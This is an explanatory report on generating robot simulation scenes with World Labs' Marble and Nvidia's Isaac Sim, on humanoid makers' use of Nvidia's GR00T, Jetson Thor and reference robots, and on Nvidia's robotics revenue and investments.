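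Marble generates the room in minutes, and most of the manual work comes afterwards. Nvidia's example kitchen came out at about half its real size. Nvidia had the user compare the stove with a cube one metre wide, double the scale, and level the room by its wall tiles. In the first physics test, the cube landed on the floor but passed through the splats because the scene did not yet have its collision mesh. According to Radiance Fields' *World Labs Releases Marble Update*, Marble now exports scenes at roughly the right scale and floor height, which should reduce this work.

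The generated kitchen is a single fixed object. A mug in the photo becomes part of the counter, so the robot can't lift it. The developer has to add a separate mug with its own shape, mass and friction. Lightwheel supplies ready-made objects with physical properties and also offers a tested table, because the generated one may not be stable enough to work on.

In both tutorials, a person controls the robot, not a policy. In Nvidia's, the user drives a wheeled robot around the kitchen with a keyboard. In Lightwheel's, a person steers an arm to check that the scene works. For the mug test, the developer would connect a trained policy to the simulated cameras and joints, then repeat the task with the mug in different places.

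### Why a convincing kitchen can behave wrongly

A photograph contains no measurement of weight or friction. An object on a tray starts to slide when the tray tilts to an angle θ at which

tan θ = μ

where μ is the friction coefficient. If μ is 0.5, the tray can tilt to about 27 degrees, but if it is 0.2, the object slides at 11. A wet tray and a dry one can look almost identical, so a robot that practised with the wrong value might drop the mug.

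Scale errors are just as hard to see, because everything in the picture shrinks together. In a half-size kitchen, a 90-centimetre counter is 45 centimetres high. A mug knocked off it reaches the floor in 0.30 seconds instead of 0.43, which leaves the robot less time to react.

Marble also has to invent whatever the camera did not capture. TechTalks' *World Labs lays out its vision for world models* (2025) describes an early test of the product in which objects lost detail as the viewer moved away from the original image. The splats and the mesh also may not match. If the mesh sticks out a centimetre beyond the visible edge of a counter, a gripper will hit something that its camera doesn't show. A wheeled robot crossing the room can tolerate that error, but a hand reaching for a thin handle may not be able to.

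### What "validate" can mean

Nvidia wrote that World Labs uses Isaac Sim to "validate its generative world models". This means the company uses a simulated robot to test the generated scenes themselves.

The simplest test of a generated world is to check that the robot rests on the floor, bumps into the counters and doesn't fall through anything, which is how Nvidia's tutorial ends. World Labs could also measure whether a generated copy of a real room has the same dimensions as the original. The most demanding test would be to run the same policy in both rooms and compare the results, which isn't possible for an invented room.

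The published work with Marble and Isaac Sim supports only the simplest meaning. World Labs' *Scaling Robotic Simulation with Marble* (2025) describes demonstrations by two robotics researchers. Hang Yin put two four-legged robots in a generated house and had a robot arm stack bins in a generated warehouse, both in Isaac Sim. Abhishek Joshi instead used MuJoCo for a kitchen task, controlling the robot remotely. The researchers added the robots and movable objects themselves, and they still wanted doors and drawers that open.

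World Labs reports that Marble cut the time spent preparing environments by more than 90%. The company also says Marble improved sim-to-real transfer, but gives no results from physical robots to support this.

Lightwheel's work has the same gap, since World Labs gives no figures for how well robot models' scores in the generated rooms match their scores in real ones. Lightwheel generates the rooms from as little as one 360-degree image and uses them in RoboFinals, its benchmark for robot models. World Labs' *Generating the World Layer* (2025) calls them "digital cousins", meaning that they resemble a real place without copying it exactly. Testing a policy in many different rooms can show whether it only works in one kitchen.

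### Robots that trained in generated scenes

The best evidence that generated scenes can train a useful robot comes from *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used neither Marble nor Isaac Sim. The researchers generated 100 tabletop scenes with different objects and backgrounds. A language model planned the layout of each scene, as in AGIBOT's Genie Sim. A 3D generator called EmbodiedGen built the scenes, and an automatic check discarded implausible scenes. Unlike a room from Marble, each scene had objects the robot could move.

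The researchers further trained π0, Physical Intelligence's VLA, with reinforcement learning for five days on eight GPUs. They then tested it on a physical arm in 12 scenes. The success rate rose from 21.7% to 75% over 240 trials. If the trials were split evenly between the two versions, the original succeeded 26 times and the retrained one 90 times.

In simulation, a policy trained on 50 scenes did 24.7 percentage points better in unfamiliar scenes than one trained on a single scene. This supports World Labs' main argument for generating many rooms instead of perfecting a few, although the study covered only picking up one object and placing it on another.

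#### World Labs' own robot experiments

World Labs gained much more robotics expertise in July 2026, when it bought SceniX, a company that copies real robot tasks into simulation. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes the method. The team records the robot, its cameras, the objects and some demonstrations, then uses them to build a simulation. It sends the same fixed series of commands to the real and simulated robots and compares how the objects move. Once the movements match, the team varies the lighting, clutter, physics and starting positions to create many versions of the task.

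Policies trained only in these simulations then controlled physical robots. In five tasks, including routing a power cord, moving test tubes and picking single pencils out of a pile, the robots each worked for an hour without human intervention. The team needed real recordings to build the simulations, so World Labs' description of "zero real-world training data" is accurate only for the policies.

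An hour without help is a strong result for cables, which are difficult to simulate, but it is a short test of reliability. If each attempt took a minute, 60 successes in a row would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5%.

World Labs also tested whether simulation can identify the better of two policies. In the test task, a two-armed robot passes a cube from one hand to the other. World Labs ran each saved version of a policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on the physical robot. Half of the trials used cube positions outside the training range. World Labs reports that policies that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot.

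For choosing between policies, the ranking is more important than the exact score. If two policies score 60% and 40% in simulation but 45% and 30% in reality, a developer would still pick the right one. Close contests are harder to judge. With n trials and a true success rate p, the typical random error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a success rate of 50% and 50 real trials, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Tests on the physical robot could therefore easily rank two policies in the wrong order if their success rates are less than about 20 points apart, so the experiment can't show that simulation ranks similar policies correctly.

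World Labs doesn't mention Marble or Isaac Sim in its account of these experiments. The results are good evidence for careful copies of real tasks, but much weaker evidence for a kitchen generated from one photo.

### Generated scenes compared with generated video

Marble and Nvidia's Cosmos are both world models, but a developer gets different things from them.

| | Marble scene in Isaac Sim | Cosmos video |
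|---|---|---|
| What the developer gets | Splats and a collision mesh | A series of images |
| If the camera turns away and back | The same blobs are still there | The model has to redraw the view consistently |
| If the robot pushes a mug | The physics engine calculates the movement | The model predicts how it will look |
| Distances | Measurable in the scene | Another program has to estimate them |
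| Water, cloth and food | Someone has to model them | The model can generate them directly |

A Marble scene suits reinforcement learning, because the robot can try thousands of actions in the same room and a program can read a mug's exact position to score each action. Cosmos is more useful when a developer already has recordings and wants to vary them, or needs to show something that is hard to simulate, such as soup spilling.

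Fei-Fei Li and SceniX's Yunzhu Li argued in July that pure video models lack the physical and spatial consistency robots need, according to TMTPost's *World Labs收购SceniX后，李飞飞与李昀烛揭秘具身智能终局*. Results from Runway, which makes video models, are evidence against a sweeping version of that claim. Runway tested eight robot policies in generated video and found a correlation of 0.95 between their simulated and real scores. It also reports better results than *PolaRiS*, a testing system that reconstructs real scenes from splats. Runway's model needs only starting images, whereas *PolaRiS* requires someone to scan the scene and set up the objects.

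Runway and World Labs each have a product to sell, and neither has tested the other's. Runway's simulations last no more than 30 seconds, which is long enough to pick up a mug but not to tidy a kitchen. A physics simulator can run for as long as the task takes.

World Labs' newer model, Atlas, combines the two approaches. It generates up to a minute of video along a camera path the user chooses, as well as splats and depth measurements. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) shows how extra photos reduce guesswork. Given one photo of a garden, the model invented the surrounding buildings, but with two more photos it showed the real cottage and main house. Atlas can use more than a hundred images of one place, which makes it better suited to copying a real workplace than to inventing one. Its controls are mainly for moving the camera, whereas Cosmos 3 can also predict what happens after a robot acts.

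### From Nvidia's partner to AMD's subsidiary

World Labs had raised about $230 million before 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026). In February 2026 it raised another $1 billion from investors including Nvidia and AMD. The design-software company Autodesk contributed $200 million, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026).

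AMD agreed in September to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares, nearly seven times what the company had raised. It completed the purchase about six weeks later, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). Li became AMD's chief scientist. Her team will keep developing its models and help AMD's engineers design future chips and software around them. World Labs released Atlas to developers on 12 November.

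Eight months after Nvidia listed World Labs as building on its platform, Nvidia's competitor AMD owned the company. In *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack*, Singal (2026) expects the deal to narrow Nvidia's lead only a little. In robotics, the products still complement each other. Marble gives Isaac Sim users more places to test robots, and Isaac Sim supplies the physics that Marble lacks. Isaac Sim 6.0 loads Gaussian splat scenes as standard files, according to Radiance Fields' *NVIDIA's Isaac Sim 6.0 Ships With NuRec Gaussian Splatting*.

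This arrangement is awkward for AMD, because customers who test Marble scenes in Isaac Sim have to use Nvidia's GPUs. AMD has a reason to steer them towards MuJoCo, which Joshi used and doesn't need an Nvidia GPU, but it is unclear whether AMD plans to. Marble exports common file types, so scenes customers have already downloaded should keep working in either simulator.

Nvidia's research project Lyra is an alternative to Marble that also generates 3D scenes from images, and Nvidia recommends it in the same tutorial that teaches developers to use Marble. Another alternative, for copying real places, is Niantic Spatial's Scaniverse app, which since July has been able to turn a 360-degree video into an Isaac Sim file with the collision mesh already aligned (Niantic Spatial, 2026). This removes one of the manual steps in the kitchen example.

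The SceniX technology brings World Labs closer to competing with Isaac Sim because it is meant for training and testing policies on many kinds of robot. World Labs offers it to "any robotics team" and calls its test tasks "customer-inspired", but doesn't name a customer. World Labs' best-documented robotics partner is still Lightwheel, which runs Marble scenes in Isaac Sim and is helping Nvidia develop the Newton physics engine. If World Labs stopped supporting Nvidia's simulator, Lightwheel would be among the first to have to change its software.

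## Other humanoid makers and Nvidia's reference robots

In March, Nvidia listed ten humanoid makers as users of Cosmos, Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, and five companies as adopters of GR00T. AGIBOT, Humanoid and NEURA Robotics are on both lists. LG Electronics and Noble Machines are only on the GR00T list, while 1X and Boston Dynamics are only on the first list. Later in the year, Nvidia also helped design two complete research robots, which Unitree and Agile Robots build and sell.

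The table combines the March lists with what Nvidia said about Jetson Thor in 2025 and in January 2026.

| Company | GR00T | Cosmos, Isaac Sim, Isaac Lab | Jetson Thor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Adopting | Yes | In its existing humanoids |
| NEURA Robotics | Adopting | Yes | In two new humanoids |
| LG Electronics | Adopting | No mention | In its home robot |
| Noble Machines | Adopting | No mention | No specific mention |
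| 1X | No mention | Yes | Evaluating it in 2025 |
| Boston Dynamics | No mention | Yes | In its existing humanoid |

### The companies adopting GR00T

Humanoid, a London company, was further along than most by the time of the March announcement. In January, Nvidia reported that Humanoid had installed Jetson Thor in its existing robots to improve how they move around and handle objects. Humanoid was also using "GR00T-enabled workflows" in development work, to simulate, train and validate new behaviours. Such workflows can include simulators and data tools as well as the model, so the phrase doesn't establish that GR00T controls the arms of any robot at a customer's site.

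NEURA Robotics, a German company, took part in the same workflows and launched two humanoids with Jetson Thor in January, a large one with a Porsche design and a smaller one for delicate handling. NEURA generates synthetic data and trains robot skills in Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, according to the most specific account of its work, *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (于, 2026), a Chinese report on Nvidia's October conference in Berlin. The report doesn't connect those skills with GR00T. NEURA may well be post-training GR00T in the simulator, but it could also be training its own model.

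The evidence is thinnest for Noble Machines. Nvidia's March announcement mentions it only once, in the sentence about adopters, and doesn't specify a robot, task or site.

#### LG's wheeled robot and its planned humanoid

LG Electronics, the South Korean appliance maker, has the most concrete plans of the four. In January it unveiled CLOiD, a wheeled home robot with Jetson Thor. In August it signed a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia that covers a second robot, a two-legged humanoid that will use GR00T, as Lilly (2026) reports in *LG Teams With NVIDIA For AI Factory Transformation And GR00T Humanoid*. The agreement also covers data centres and cars.

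Under the same memorandum, LG will validate the wheeled CLOiD at its washing machine factory in Tennessee. Because LG owns the factory, it can test the robot on a real production line without persuading a customer, and it can stop the line if something goes wrong. The drawback is that LG will be judging its own robot, and an outside manufacturer would probably be quicker to complain if it were slow.

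LG's humanoid is a bigger technical step than the change of model suggests because, unlike AGIBOT's wheeled robots, it needs a whole-body controller as well as GR00T. LG will have to write one, buy one or adapt an existing one such as Nvidia's SONIC. The humanoid is still a plan, since a memorandum of understanding usually doesn't oblige either company to deliver a product. It is unclear when LG will show a working robot.

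### 1X: a world model that steers the robot

1X makes NEO, a humanoid for the home. When Nvidia launched the first GR00T model in March 2025, it showed 1X's robot tidying a room with a post-trained version. A year later, Nvidia's list of GR00T adopters did not include 1X, which had by then built its own model for the same purpose.

The 1X World Model predicts video, and 1X first used it for testing. Given a camera image and a planned series of movements, the model generates what the robot would see next, so engineers can estimate whether a policy will work before running it on NEO. In January 2026, the company presented a version that also controls the robot. It takes a camera image and a written instruction and generates a short video of NEO carrying it out. A second network then works out which movements would produce that video, and the robot makes them.

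This splits the work of a world action model in two. With v for the coming images, a for the actions, o for the camera images so far, l for the instruction and s for the robot's state,

p(v, a | o, l, s) = p(v | o, l, s) × p(a | v, o, l, s)

DreamZero, the Nvidia research model behind GR00T N2, learns the left side of the equation with one network, while 1X trains a separate network for each factor on the right. The video network can learn from recordings of people. The action network needs recordings of the robot, but they don't have to show useful tasks. Once the video shows the cup landing in the sink, the instruction adds little, so the action network mainly has to learn how NEO's joints move its body. When the robot fails, an engineer can watch the predicted video to see what it was trying to do.

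Like DreamZero, the system acts on its predictions even when they are wrong. It also has to generate a whole clip before moving, and the cup may tip over in the meantime.

Nvidia's DreamGen uses the same two steps to make training data, where speed matters much less. 1X therefore has its own version of something Cosmos offers, and it is unclear what 1X still uses from Cosmos. Isaac Lab would be useful to 1X for training NEO's balance. 1X was only evaluating Jetson Thor, Nvidia's onboard computer for robots, when it launched in August 2025, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Jetson AGX Thor dev kit for physical AI and robotics*.

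### Boston Dynamics: Google's models and Nvidia's computer

In January 2026, Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai controls, announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to put the Gemini Robotics models on its humanoid, Atlas. Boston Dynamics contributes the robot and long experience of making legged machines balance, while DeepMind contributes the upper-level models, which interpret a scene and an instruction and decide how to handle the objects. Boston Dynamics also planned to send Atlas robots to DeepMind so that researchers there could train and test on the physical robot.

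The same week, Nvidia announced that Boston Dynamics had integrated Jetson Thor into its existing humanoid. It's unclear from either announcement where the Gemini models will run, but Atlas could run a Google model on an Nvidia computer, with a whole-body controller trained in Nvidia's simulator. Agility has tried a similar combination with Digit. Nvidia can therefore supply most of the tools around a robot's main model even if the robot's maker chooses another company's model.

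The evidence about Thor comes from Nvidia, and a company listed as an early adopter may use different hardware in its finished robot. GamesBeat names Boston Dynamics, Figure and Agility among Thor's early adopters in 2025. A year later, Agility chose IGX Thor instead for Digit 5. Boston Dynamics could also switch before it builds Atlas in large numbers.

### A research humanoid with Unitree's body

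On 1 June 2026 Nvidia announced what it calls the first open reference design for a humanoid, meant for university laboratories. Chip companies often publish reference designs, which are worked examples of a product built around their chip. Customers can copy the design or buy the product ready-made.

The body is Unitree's H2 Plus, which is nearly 1.8 metres tall and weighs 68 kilograms. Sharpa supplies the two five-fingered hands, each with 22 degrees of freedom. The body has another 31, so a policy has 75 independent movements to control. The robot has a wide-angle stereo camera in the head, a camera at each wrist and a sensor that measures the body's motion. Each arm can carry 7 kilograms in normal use and 15 at its peak.

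The onboard computer is a Jetson Thor T5000, and developers can set its power limit between 40 and 130 watts. The battery stores 0.972 kilowatt-hours and lasts about three hours, so the robot uses about 324 watts on average. A Thor running at 130 watts would use about 40% of that, which gives researchers a reason to keep their models small.

Nvidia supplies software for data collection, simulation, training, testing and running the finished model. Laboratories can use all of it or connect selected parts to their own programs, and they keep control of their recordings and logs. Nvidia also promised a version of the workflow for Unitree's smaller G1, which many laboratories already own. That version may reach more researchers than the new robot, since laboratories with a G1 won't have to buy another humanoid.

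Nvidia says ETH Zurich, Stanford, the University of California San Diego and Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle, will use the design. Unitree is due to start selling it in late 2026. Nvidia's researchers will use it too, so some problems they find on this robot may lead to changes in GR00T.

### Agile ONE SN

Agile Robots worked with Nvidia before it offered a research humanoid. Nvidia's *European Robot Makers Adopt NVIDIA Isaac, Omniverse and Halos* describes the company post-training GR00T N1, the first version, in Isaac Lab so that its two-armed factory robots could do various industrial tasks. In November 2025 the company launched Agile ONE, a full-size industrial humanoid with an AI model trained on data from real industrial work (Agile Robots, 2025). The smaller research robot followed at Nvidia's Berlin conference on 21 October 2026.

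杨 lists most of its specifications. They are set beside those of the Unitree version here:

| | Unitree H2 Plus version | Agile ONE SN |
|---|---|---|
| Due | Late 2026 | Early 2027 |
| Height | Nearly 1.8 m | 1.4 m |
| Weight | 68 kg | 40 kg |
| Load per arm | 7 kg | 3 kg |
| Degrees of freedom, body | 31 | 31 |
| Hands | Sharpa Wave, 22 degrees of freedom each | WUJI Hand 2, 20 degrees of freedom each |
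| Onboard computer | Jetson Thor | Jetson Thor |
| Main sensors | Head and wrist cameras, motion sensor | Head and wrist cameras, laser scanner, motion sensor |

The smaller body is an advantage in a laboratory, where humanoids fall often. The energy a falling robot releases is roughly

E = mgh

where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is how far its centre of mass drops. If the centre of mass starts at half the robot's height and ends at the floor, the Unitree version releases about 600 joules and Agile ONE SN about 275. The lighter robot is less likely to break a hand, or to injure the student standing next to it. In exchange, 3 kilograms per arm rules out much of the lifting that warehouses want humanoids for.

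The hands come from Wuji, a company in Shenzhen. Each has touch sensors and adjusts its force 1,000 times a second. A fingertip closing at half a metre a second moves only half a millimetre between adjustments, so the hand can ease its grip almost as soon as it touches an egg. Since Unitree is also Chinese, both of Nvidia's reference robots rely on Chinese hardware, and new trade restrictions could interrupt the supply of either.

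Agile ONE SN comes with GR00T preconfigured, along with tools for data collection, simulation, training and deployment, according to EconoTimes' *Agile Robots’ Agile ONE SN Pairs Nvidia Tech With Two Wuji Hands* (2026). It is unclear which version of GR00T buyers will get. Agile Robots says developers can transfer skills from this robot to the full-size Agile ONE. The two bodies differ in reach and strength, so a skill would probably need more training to work on the full-size robot.

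#### From weeks to days

Nvidia's main practical claim is that connecting these tools could cut setup time from weeks to days. 杨 describes setup time as the time developers spend preparing their working environment. The claim is plausible because a laboratory that combines a body, hands and a computer from different suppliers has to write the drivers, calibrate the cameras and build an accurate virtual copy of the robot. If one company does this work once, hundreds of laboratories don't have to repeat it.

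But setup is a small part of a research project. If it falls from four weeks to four days, a student on a four-year doctorate saves less than 2% of their time. Collecting demonstrations and finding out why a policy fails will take as long as before. No laboratory outside the two companies has yet published a measurement of the time saved, and none can until the robots arrive.

#### How many Agile Robots plans to make

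Agile Robots' chief executive, Zhaopeng Chen, expects the company to make between 1,000 and 2,000 compact humanoids in 2027 (TechNode, *Agile Robots plans up to 2,000 research humanoids through Nvidia partnership*, 2026). Production is due to start by the end of 2026. The total includes both the Agile ONE SN and the Agile ONE S, the body the SN is based on.

That is an ambitious number for research robots. It at least matches the number of Figure 03s that Figure had built by November. If a typical laboratory bought two, Agile Robots would need 500 to 1,000 laboratories as customers. Stanford and ETH Zurich, the two universities Chen mentioned as potential customers, are also on Nvidia's list of users for the Unitree version, so the two robots partly compete for the same buyers.

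Nvidia won't earn much from the computers inside the robots. Even if all 2,000 carried a Jetson Thor at the list price of $4,999, the modules would bring in about $10 million. Nvidia must be interested in the project mostly for other reasons, such as selling training hardware to laboratories and having their students learn its software.

### Isaac OS: keeping the robot on time

A trained policy needs other programs to read the robot's cameras, pass it the images, and send its commands to the motors. Many developers use ROS, an open-source framework that gives these programs common ways to exchange data. Washabaugh (2026), in *NVIDIA Isaac ROS 5.0 Advances Agentic, Open Source Robotics Development*, puts the number of ROS users at nearly 1.3 million. Nvidia makes its own ROS packages, called Isaac ROS, which run some of this work faster on its GPUs.

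In October Nvidia announced a second option, Isaac OS. Despite its name, 杨 describes it as an open-source runtime, a software layer that connects AI models, sensors, motion control and the robot's hardware. Nvidia built it on Holoscan, its existing platform for processing sensor data. Nvidia emphasises Isaac OS's deterministic timing, which means that each step always finishes within a known time.

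Timing is one reason a policy can perform better in simulation than on a real robot. A simulator can pause its virtual world while the network calculates, so the policy always acts on a fresh image. A real robot keeps moving during the calculation. If its hand is moving at one metre a second and the network takes 20 milliseconds longer than usual, the hand will be two centimetres from its expected position. Engineers can handle a constant delay fairly easily by including it in the simulation. A varying delay is much harder to handle, and Isaac OS is meant to prevent it in both the simulator and the robot.

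Hexagon Robotics, which was also among the ten humanoid makers in March, and Bear Robotics are already developing products that combine Isaac OS with Jetson Thor for mapping, finding a robot's position and warehouse work. Neither 杨 nor EconoTimes lists Isaac OS among the software that comes with Agile ONE SN, although it would suit the robot well.

### Halos, and the integrations that are still unfinished

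Halos for Robotics, the safety system that Agility is building into Digit 5, combines Nvidia's inspection laboratory with hardware and software. Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*, describes the technical parts:

- IGX Thor runs the AI models, while a component called Holoscan Sensor Bridge connects the sensors to it.
- Halos OS is the safety software. It includes Halos Core, which supports the robot's safety-related functions.
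- Safety applications use cameras outside the robot to extend what it can detect, and AI agents to adjust its behaviour.

The outside cameras cover areas that a robot's onboard sensors can't see, however good those sensors are. A humanoid carrying a crate towards the end of a shelf can't see a worker coming round the corner, but a ceiling camera can. The software can then slow the robot before the two meet. The robot still needs its own protection, because the camera or the network may fail.

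Other robot makers are at an earlier stage than Agility. 杨 reports that several were evaluating the system in October. 于 and Rojas both report that Agile Robots plans to connect the safety functions of Agile ONE SN to Halos but had not finished when it announced the robot. Nvidia's announcement of the Unitree version doesn't mention Halos. The safety feature it lists is an emergency stop on the remote control.

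It is unclear how Agile ONE SN will integrate Halos as planned, because Halos depends on IGX Thor and the robot has a Jetson Thor. Agile Robots might use only some of the software or add a separate safety computer. This is a modest problem for research, because a laboratory with trained staff and an emergency stop can manage without the full system. It would matter much more if a university wanted to test the robot in a hospital.

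IGX Thor has since obtained a safety certificate from TÜV Rheinland, according to *엔비디아 부사장 "美 제조업 부흥, 인간·기계 협업에 달렸다"* (권, 2026), a Korean report on Nvidia's December conference in Washington. The certificate makes the computer easier to use in a certified robot, but it doesn't cover the legs, the battery or the policy, so a humanoid maker still has to show that the whole machine is safe.

### A head start for laboratories, or a default for the industry?

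Few research groups can build a good humanoid. *I Am GR00T*, an article on the electronics site Hackster, argues for reference robots on the grounds that laboratories often spend years and millions of dollars on motors, balance and custom hands before they can start on higher-level skills. A shared robot also makes results easier to compare. If Stanford publishes a policy for folding shirts, ETH Zurich can test it on an identical robot, which is rarely possible when every laboratory builds its own. Deepak Pathak of Skild AI, whose robot brain competes with GR00T, welcomed the Unitree design in Nvidia's June announcement, though Nvidia is also an investor in Skild.

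Some of these benefits don't depend on Nvidia, since laboratories could already buy a Unitree G1, and many did. The reference robots add dexterous hands, a powerful computer and software that works with both from the start. These additions save weeks, while the savings of years that *I Am GR00T* describes apply to laboratories that would otherwise build the robot themselves.

Jungco (2026), in *Nvidia, Unitree, and Sharpa Launch New Humanoid Robot for Physical AI Research*, reads the June robot as a sign that Nvidia wants to provide the software, workflow and reference hardware as well as the chips. Nvidia has a commercial reason to equip researchers, who tend to keep the tools they know. A student who spends four years post-training GR00T and writing tasks for Isaac Lab will probably suggest the same tools to an employer.

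Nvidia has given companies more reasons to keep using its tools. At the Berlin conference, it published three sample workflows for DGX Station, its desktop AI computer, including one that improves GR00T N1.7 with reinforcement learning. It also released Human 1M, a dataset of human activity filmed from three angles, but reserved the complete version for members of its Cosmos Coalition.

The reference robots give laboratories a fairly weak reason to use GR00T itself. A laboratory owns its recordings and can run a different VLA on Jetson Thor, as Nvidia itself advertised in January for Reachy 2, an open-source humanoid from Hugging Face. Researchers also have a professional reason to replace GR00T, since they publish papers about models that perform better. Replacing Nvidia's computer and simulator would take far more work and lead to few papers. The reference robots are therefore likely to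 help Nvidia's hardware and simulation tools more than GR00T.

Nvidia doesn't sell either robot, so it isn't competing directly with humanoid makers. Rojas compares its role to its data centre business, where it supplies the computing and software and other companies sell the finished product. But Nvidia chooses whose body and hands go into the design, and then promotes them at its own conferences. Unitree and Agile Robots could take laboratory sales from AGIBOT's G2, which researchers have already used with GR00T, and from NEURA's smaller humanoid.

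The direct threat to Figure and Boston Dynamics is small, because a 40-kilogram research robot that lifts 3 kilograms can't do the work they are targeting. Humanoid and NEURA face a larger threat. Both are adopting GR00T for industrial robots, and both are European, like their competitor Agile Robots. If skills do carry over from Agile ONE SN to the full-size Agile ONE, every laboratory that buys the research robot could end up producing skills for Agile Robots.

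## What Nvidia earns, what it owns and who competes with it

A robot maker can download GR00T N1.7, Isaac Lab and Cosmos 3 for free, use them to develop a humanoid, and sell it. Nvidia earns its money from the hardware the software requires. Isaac Sim requires Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia supports GR00T only on its own hardware, and generating thousands of videos with Cosmos takes a lot of processors.

Economists call products like these complements, because each makes the other more useful. Cheaper robot software lets more companies afford to train robots, just as cheaper petrol leads people to buy more cars. Nvidia benefits even if a company rejects GR00T, as Figure has, as long as it trains its own model on Nvidia's processors.

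### Processors, robot computers, workstations and licences

Training processors are the most expensive items, and many robot companies use them without buying any from Nvidia. Agility rents computing from Amazon, and Figure has signed up to rent it from Nscale. The cloud company buys the GPUs and recovers the cost through the rent, so Nvidia gets paid before the robots bring in any revenue, often years before.

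Nvidia earns money from onboard computers once per robot, so this income depends on how many humanoids companies build. It also earns money from workstations, because engineers need an RTX graphics card to build scenes in Isaac Sim and can use the same card to post-train GR00T 2.

Income from licences is harder to trace. Nvidia sells subscriptions that add technical support to its business software. The licences for GR00T N1.7 and Cosmos 3 already allow commercial use, so a robot maker that subscribes is mostly paying for the support.

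### What the accounts say about robotics

None of Nvidia's published revenue categories covers robotics alone. Nvidia reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. The remaining $8.2 billion came from its Edge Computing category, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's stock-market filing.

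Nvidia includes robotics in Edge Computing, along with PCs, games consoles, workstations, cars and base stations that run AI for mobile networks. The whole category makes up 7% of revenue, down from 10% in Nvidia's recalculated figures for a year earlier. Sales outside data centres grew 42% in a year, but data-centre sales more than doubled.

Nvidia introduced this category in 2026. Before that, it reported gaming, professional graphics, cars and other products separately, according to Our World in Data (2026). The old results had no robotics figure either. They had a section headed "Automotive and Robotics", but the revenue given there was for automotive only. In May, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said Nvidia had changed the categories because it wanted investors to understand the business better. The new categories are less informative for anyone interested in robots or cars.

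Nvidia also mentions a total for "physical AI", its term for AI in robots, vehicles and other machines:

| Category | Period | Revenue | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Computing | Quarter to October 2026 | $8.2 billion | 7.1% |
| Physical AI | 12 months to April 2026 | Over $9 billion | About 3.6% |
| Physical AI | 12 months to January 2026 | $6 billion | 2.8% |
| Automotive | 12 months to January 2026 | $2.35 billion | 1.1% |

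The $9 billion comes from Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the $6 billion from The Energy Mag and the automotive figure from Tom's Hardware.

The two physical AI figures cover periods that overlap by nine months, so the $3 billion rise between them means that physical AI revenue from February to April 2026 was about $3 billion higher than in the same months of 2025. All of Edge Computing grew by only $1.4 billion between those quarters. Unless Nvidia changed its definition, the physical AI total must therefore include a good deal of data-centre hardware, presumably processors that companies use to train cars and robots.

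Cars probably account for most of the $9 billion. In August, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said that carmakers and related companies had spent $8 billion in 12 months on equipment for their own data centres (Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026)). So $9 billion is a generous upper limit for robotics, and the figure for humanoids could easily be a small fraction of that.

### Computers for 100,000 humanoids

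Suppose that humanoid makers buy 100,000 Jetson Thor T5000 modules at the list price of $4,999:

100,000 × $4,999 ≈ $500 million

That is less than half a percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the latest quarter. To match that revenue, Nvidia would have to sell computers for 21.5 million robots.

The example's figure of 100,000 robots is also optimistic. IDC estimates that AGIBOT's 8,600 shipments in the first half of 2026 were 35% of the world total, which would mean all makers shipped about 25,000 humanoids in those six months. At that rate, shipping 100,000 would take about two years. Many of those robots carry cheaper computers, and large customers presumably negotiate discounts.

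Training brings Nvidia far more money per customer than onboard computers do. Figure's contract with Nscale starts at $3.5 billion. Some of that will pay for buildings, electricity and Nscale's profit, but if half reaches Nvidia, it will earn as much from this contract as from the onboard computers of 350,000 humanoids. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) calls demand for AI infrastructure the main influence on Nvidia's results. For the next few years, humanoid companies will affect those results mainly by using data centres.

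### Shares in its customers

Nvidia has invested in four of the five younger companies in its March announcement, partly through its venture arm, NVentures, but has no documented stake in the fifth, AGIBOT. Nvidia has also invested in FieldAI. The amounts in the table are what each company raised from all its investors.

| Company | Date | Round | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | February 2024 | Series B | $675 million |
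| Figure | September 2025 | Series C | Over $1 billion |
| FieldAI | August 2025 | Two rounds, announced together | $405 million |
| Skild AI | January 2026 | Series C | About $1.4 billion |
| World Labs | February 2026 | Not named | $1 billion |
| Agility | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The companies did not publish how much Nvidia invested in these rounds. Bloomberg reported at the time that Nvidia put $50 million into Figure's 2024 round, about 7% of the total, and that it planned to invest $25 million in Skild AI in 2025. If those sums are typical, Nvidia is a minor shareholder. The $1 billion investment it was reportedly discussing with Figure in October 2026 would be 20 times the reported 2024 sum.

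In July, Agility Robotics (2026) listed Nvidia among its "strategic investors and partners", without giving a date or an amount. Nvidia's shares in World Labs probably became AMD shares, because AMD paid for the company in its own stock. Nvidia may therefore own a little of its main competitor in GPUs, if it hasn't sold.

In a November filing, Nvidia mentioned an agreement to acquire Hugging Face, a much larger purchase that could affect all of these companies. Most developers of open AI models publish their work on Hugging Face, which also runs LeRobot, the open-source robotics project whose recording format GR00T uses. Nvidia had already added Isaac and GR00T to LeRobot in March to connect its 2 million robotics developers with Hugging Face's 13 million users, according to The Robot Report.

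If the purchase goes through, Nvidia will own the place where many users of its competitors' open robot models find them. It would have little to gain from removing those models, since most of them run on its GPUs. But it could make GR00T the first model a newcomer sees, and it would learn which competing models are becoming popular.

### Does the money come back as chip purchases?

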